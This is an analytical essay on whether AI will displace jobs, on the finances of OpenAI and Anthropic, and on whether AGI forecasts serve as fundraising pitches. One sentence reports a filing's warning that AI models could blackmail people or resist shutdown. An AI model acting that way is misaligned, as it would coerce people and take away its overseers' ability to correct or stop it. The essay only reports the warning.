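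The November figures shouldn't be blamed on AI. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, and language models can't do physical work such as cleaning hotel rooms. One economist Rainey quotes thought hiring had stalled because most people who wanted a job already had one. The figures are good evidence against mass unemployment, but they also show that people with jobs are fairly safe while people without them struggle to get hired, which is bad for new graduates whatever the cause.

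### Does 2025 tell us anything about better AI?

Boyle was describing an economy that used the AI of 2025 and earlier. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, and companies could not have laid people off because of software that did not yet exist. Kolko makes a related point that research in this area takes months to produce, so it always describes AI as it was. Using Boyle's observation to predict that office jobs are safe would be a similar mistake to judging the future of machine intelligence from the Perceptron.

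The timing of layoffs strengthens the objection. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) reports that the bank's Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, low unemployment during an expansion is weak evidence that they don't plan to cut jobs. Goldman expects the current pattern of little hiring and little firing to last through 2027, with larger displacement in later years (Cameron, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*).

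The best defense of Boyle is that much stronger models came out between his episode and June 2026, yet employment of experienced workers in the jobs most exposed to AI was still well above its 2022 level. Job cuts, like profits, may not come until companies reorganize, and Kolko points out that the people who make those decisions may have their own jobs at risk.

That defense works against anyone who expects layoffs to follow automatically from a new model, but not against Amodei, whose forecast of one to five years leaves companies plenty of time to reorganize. The widening gap for young workers is roughly what the early stages of his prediction would look like. If he is right, older staff should next start leaving exposed jobs at a higher rate, and employment of people in their thirties and forties should start to fall behind. A recession would be a harder test for Boyle's side, because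 it would give employers a reason to make the cuts they had put off. The result would depend on whether they hired people back afterwards.

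## AGI as a story for raising money

In his two 2025 episodes on AI finance, Boyle mentions AGI once each, and both times he is joking. In October he said Musk seemed to think the best way to build it was "to have his companies date each other". The November joke was the one about AGI making money obsolete. Both jokes rely on an argument that Boyle mostly leaves his audience to fill in. It goes roughly like this:

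Premise 1: AI companies, above all OpenAI, have promised to spend much more than they can pay for. Boyle says this repeatedly.

The second premise is that they therefore have to keep attracting money from investors, lenders or governments. Boyle says this too, most clearly when he describes OpenAI as betting that capital markets "will keep playing along".

The third premise is that promises of AGI help to justify the price investors pay. Boyle doesn't quite say this in either episode. It is an inference from his jokes and his remarks about how companies describe AI to governments.

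The conclusion is that listeners should hear those promises as a sales pitch. This is also an inference, though it fits his story about the chip-equipment firm that was really advertising its stock.

### OpenAI's bills

OpenAI's projected revenue for 2025 was about $20 billion, so its $1.4 trillion of commitments equaled 70 years of revenue at that rate. OpenAI was talking about selling shares to the public in 2026 at a valuation of $1 trillion. Boyle thought the sale might raise $60 billion, or just over 4 percent of the commitments.

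He then turned to OpenAI's deal with AMD, a chipmaker that competes with Nvidia. AMD had given OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. If AMD's share price tripled, the stock would be worth almost $100 billion. But OpenAI would also have to meet undisclosed milestones and buy six gigawatts of AMD chips. (The industry measures data centers by the electricity they use, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of one nuclear power station.) Friar had put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at about $50 billion, including $35 billion for the chips. At that price, OpenAI would have to spend about $300 billion to get the AMD stock.

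The $300 billion was presumably part of the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI planned to spend anyway, so the deal may be less absurd than it sounds. If so, AMD was offering a generous rebate of up to a third, but OpenAI would still have to find the rest of the money. Boyle added the $100 billion that Nvidia had pledged, which brought the total to $200 billion and left OpenAI $1.2 trillion short. The share sale would reduce the shortfall only to $1.14 trillion.

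Circular financing can't close a gap of this size, because most of the money has to come from outside it. According to the figures Boyle gave in October, each gigawatt under the Nvidia deal would cost $50 billion to $60 billion. Nvidia would receive about $35 billion of that for its chips and might put $10 billion back into OpenAI if OpenAI's sales kept pace, which would leave at least $40 billion to come from other sources.

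The gap is less alarming than it looks for two reasons. Boyle conceded in October that many of the deals leave plenty of room to back out, so the commitments are not like ordinary debts. OpenAI also doesn't have to pay them all at once. Spread evenly over eight years, for example, $1.4 trillion is $175 billion a year. A company with $20 billion of revenue could reach that in a little over three years if its sales doubled every year, but the payments would then use all its revenue, leaving nothing for staff.

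The need for outside money also varies a lot between companies. In October Boyle expected the largest American technology firms to generate more than $200 billion of free cash flow in 2026, after paying for their data centers, and he called their balance sheets strong. In November he said the real risk lay with the private AI labs and their backers. Mallaby and Patterson, in *The AI Bubble + The Productivity Paradox + India’s AI Summit*, worry specifically about an OpenAI bubble. Boyle's forecast for the big firms may be out of date, since four of them planned to spend over $740 billion in 2026, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026).

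### Anthropic's accounts

In October 2025 Boyle called OpenAI "a money furnace" and Anthropic "a smaller money furnace". In November he explained why by citing Paul Kedrosky, an investor he had heard on the *Odd Lots* podcast, who said AI models had negative unit economics, meaning the company loses money on each sale and so loses more as it grows. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, but every chatbot answer uses chips and electricity. Boyle's example was OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2, which *Forbes* thought might be losing $15 million a day.

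A year later Anthropic filed to sell shares, which gave the public the type of document Boyle trusts most. According to press reports collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting adjustment caused by the company's rising valuation. The operating loss, a better guide to the business, was $693 million.

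Raso (2026), in *I'm Not Convinced The AI Bubble Exists*, points out that the filing also reports $2.08 earned for every dollar spent on computing. That means computing takes about 48 cents of each dollar of revenue. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, at about 44 percent. On either figure, the company does not appear to lose money on every sale.

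Boyle was right that costs rise almost in line with use. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging for tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A customer who uses twice as many tokens therefore also pays Anthropic more. The claim about unit economics may still have been true of OpenAI in 2025, when few ChatGPT users paid.

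Anthropic's third quarter gave Boyle's skepticism more support. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported revenue of about $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a $974 million profit in the second quarter. The company had spent about $5 billion on computing at short notice. That spending suggests a shortage of chips, which is also expensive, rather than the half-empty data centers Boyle had warned about.

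Anthropic, like OpenAI, has committed to spending far more on computing than it currently earns. In December 2025 Amodei said he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", a remark Fortune (2026) recalled the following June. By November Rijo reported $895.4 billion of computing commitments. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, much less than OpenAI's 70 but still a very large bet on growth. If computing still takes 48 cents of each dollar of revenue, Anthropic needs about $1.9 trillion of revenue over the life of those contracts. According to Global Rift, its share sale on 19 November was the largest in history and raised $81.3 billion, which is 9 percent of the commitments.

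Raso answers that data centers are one-off purchases, so spending will plummet once the companies have built them. This is plausible for the land and the buildings, but chips, which need replacing, make up 70 percent of the cost by Friar's figures. Boyle noted in October 2025 that the average rent for an Nvidia A100, a leading chip in 2020, had fallen from $2.40 an hour to about $1.65, with some owners accepting 40 cents.

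The AI industry's revenue has grown much faster than Boyle's 2025 figures would have led most listeners to expect. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion of combined annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July. That is a twentieth of the $2 trillion a year that Bain thought AI companies would need. To earn all of that themselves, the two companies would have to double their revenue roughly every year until the end of 2030. They have recently grown faster than that, but from a much smaller base.

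The labs also have to keep their customers. Boyle doubted that the labs would share in any productivity gains, partly because their models may be easy to copy. He pointed to the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which had built a competitive model cheaply. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some businesses have since reacted to large AI bills by setting spending limits or switching part of their work to cheaper Chinese models. An investor in a lab is therefore betting both that very capable AI will arrive and that this particular lab will be able to charge a lot for it, so OpenAI's shareholders could lose money even if Altman is right about AGI.

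### "Too important to fail"

Boyle's account of how companies present AI begins with the difficulty of getting loans for chips. Friar had said that data center buildings last 25 or 30 years and are easy to finance, but that people were still working out how long a leading chip stays useful. Boyle said more bluntly that each new chip makes the old ones worth less, so banks don't want them as security. If the government guaranteed the loans, banks would lend more and charge less interest.

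Boyle said AI companies describe their work as a matter of national security, comparable to the Manhattan Project or the space race. If they can convince officials that AI is "too important to fail", a government guarantee starts to make sense. He added that once people call something existential, they stop limiting what they spend on it. He found such claims hard to reconcile with products such as AI girlfriends.

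The day after Friar's remark, Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). Boyle was not reassured, because a month earlier OpenAI had sent the White House a letter asking it to extend tax credits for semiconductors to data centers and electrical equipment. A tax credit isn't a guarantee, so the letter didn't contradict Altman's denial, but either would move some of the cost to taxpayers. Boyle had good evidence that OpenAI wanted public money and much weaker evidence that it expected a bailout.

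Boyle mostly describes companies asking for subsidies by talking about China, which they can do without mentioning AGI. In 2026 he came closer to saying that AGI is a story for raising money. According to Summify's *Everything Is the AI Bet*, a summary of an episode by the podcaster Tom Bilyeu, Boyle argues that emotion drives the average investor and that the story around AI feeds that emotion.

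The best evidence for the premise comes from SpaceX, which went public in June. Landymore reports that Musk promised investors $1 trillion of annual revenue before the end of the decade, and that the company predicted its AI sales might eventually reach $26.5 trillion, more than China's GDP. Sales that large would probably require AI to do a large share of the world's work, so at least one company has used something very like AGI to sell shares. Boyle's joke about money also shows why the pitch is awkward. Investors need an AI powerful enough to justify the price but not so powerful that their profits become worthless.

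### The metaverse as a precedent

In *Mark Zuckerberg Spent $88 Billion on a World With No Legs*, from April 2026, Boyle revisited an earlier technology that executives and consultants had agreed about. Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook "Meta" in October 2021 and predicted that within ten years a billion people would use the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds. The animated people in the presentation had no legs. Meta later showed avatars with legs, which it had produced using motion capture.

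Serious institutions also made large forecasts for the metaverse. McKinsey's *Metaverse Talks* put its potential value at up to $5 trillion by 2030 and called it "too big for companies to ignore". Citigroup estimated a market of $8 trillion to $13 trillion, with about five billion users. Chief executives expected 15 percent of their companies' revenue to come from the metaverse, perhaps as early as 2027. Somebody paid $450,000 for a virtual plot next to Snoop Dogg's, and Boyle said the buyer's plot was later worth about $100. Meta spent roughly $88 billion over seven years and attracted very few users.

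Citigroup reached its forecast of five billion metaverse users partly by defining the metaverse broadly enough that people could enter it from an ordinary phone or computer. Forecasts of AGI have the same weakness, since an executive can predict an earlier date by choosing a definition that is easier to meet.

But the metaverse is an odd precedent for an argument about fundraising, because Zuckerberg paid for it with Meta's advertising profits and didn't need to raise money. Meta's share price even rose on news that he would cut the budget. He most likely believed his own forecast. The episode is a good reason to distrust confident executives, but it isn't evidence that they make these predictions to attract capital.

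Zuckerberg has since moved on to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In an August 2026 essay, he said it was a few years away. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, called the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". Meta's shareholders do have to tolerate the spending, but the company has much less need than OpenAI to persuade outside investors to fund it.

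More importantly, hardly anyone wanted the metaverse, while customers paid Anthropic about $17 billion in three months. Boyle also chose a forecast he already knew had failed. To decide how much to discount executives' claims about AI, a listener needs to look at their past claims about AI, including the ones that proved right.

### Does the motive matter?

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts and found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, which is the error you would expect from a sales pitch. But AI experts had expected slower progress than actually occurred, and the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) had missed by more. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Heavily discounting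 the executives' forecasts because of their motives would probably have been less accurate than taking them at face value.

Eighteen months of revenue figures and test scores make it harder to dismiss a forecast just because of who made it. They can't establish when AGI will arrive, and the executives may be further off about that.

The argument also has a logical problem. If Altman would predict AGI whether or not it was coming, his prediction would be worthless as evidence. It would make sense to ignore it, but not to conclude from it that AGI is far away.

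People who don't run AI companies have made similar forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research made the current systems possible, left Google in 2023. He said in Toronto in November 2026 that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Fundraising doesn't explain his view, but he could still be wrong. The US Navy was wrong about the Perceptron in 1958, even though it wasn't trying to raise money from investors.

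The fundraising explanation also fits poorly with events in September 2026, when Amodei called for AI development to slow down and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. People selling a product don't normally ask the government to delay it. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies were trying to shape the rules to suit themselves.

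Sacks has a point, since a trillion-dollar company can afford expensive safety tests more easily than a new rival can. A company about to sell shares may also lose little by hinting that its product is dangerously powerful. Anthropic warned in its filing that its models could blackmail people or resist being shut down, though companies tend to list every possible danger in these documents so that shareholders can't sue them later. But if promises, warnings and requests for regulation all count as sales pitches, nothing an executive says could count against the theory. It would be better to judge the companies by the real sacrifices they accept, and Amodei's waiting period would be one if it became law.

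### What the models can do

The most useful evidence about AGI doesn't depend on whether the people promoting it are sincere. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the time horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks.

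In November 2026 OpenAI, the company Boyle trusts least on this subject, released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, the calculation that takes up most of a language model's running time. Multiplying two large square grids of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, where n is the number of rows. Decades of research had cut the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the limit to be 2. The proof establishes that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). OpenAI has an enormous financial motive to exaggerate what its models can do, but it wrote the proof in a form that a program called Lean can check line by line, and the motive can't affect whether the proof passes.

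These results make Boyle's suspicion of executives less important than it was in 2025, because people no longer have to take Altman's word that the models are improving quickly. They still don't show that AI can do most intellectual work. Proofs can be checked, as can answers to the tasks behind METR's 27-hour figure, but much office work is more like the consultants' brand case, in which a wrong recommendation could read better than a right one. METR does find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But its time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, and few employers would accept that failure rate in work such as accounting.
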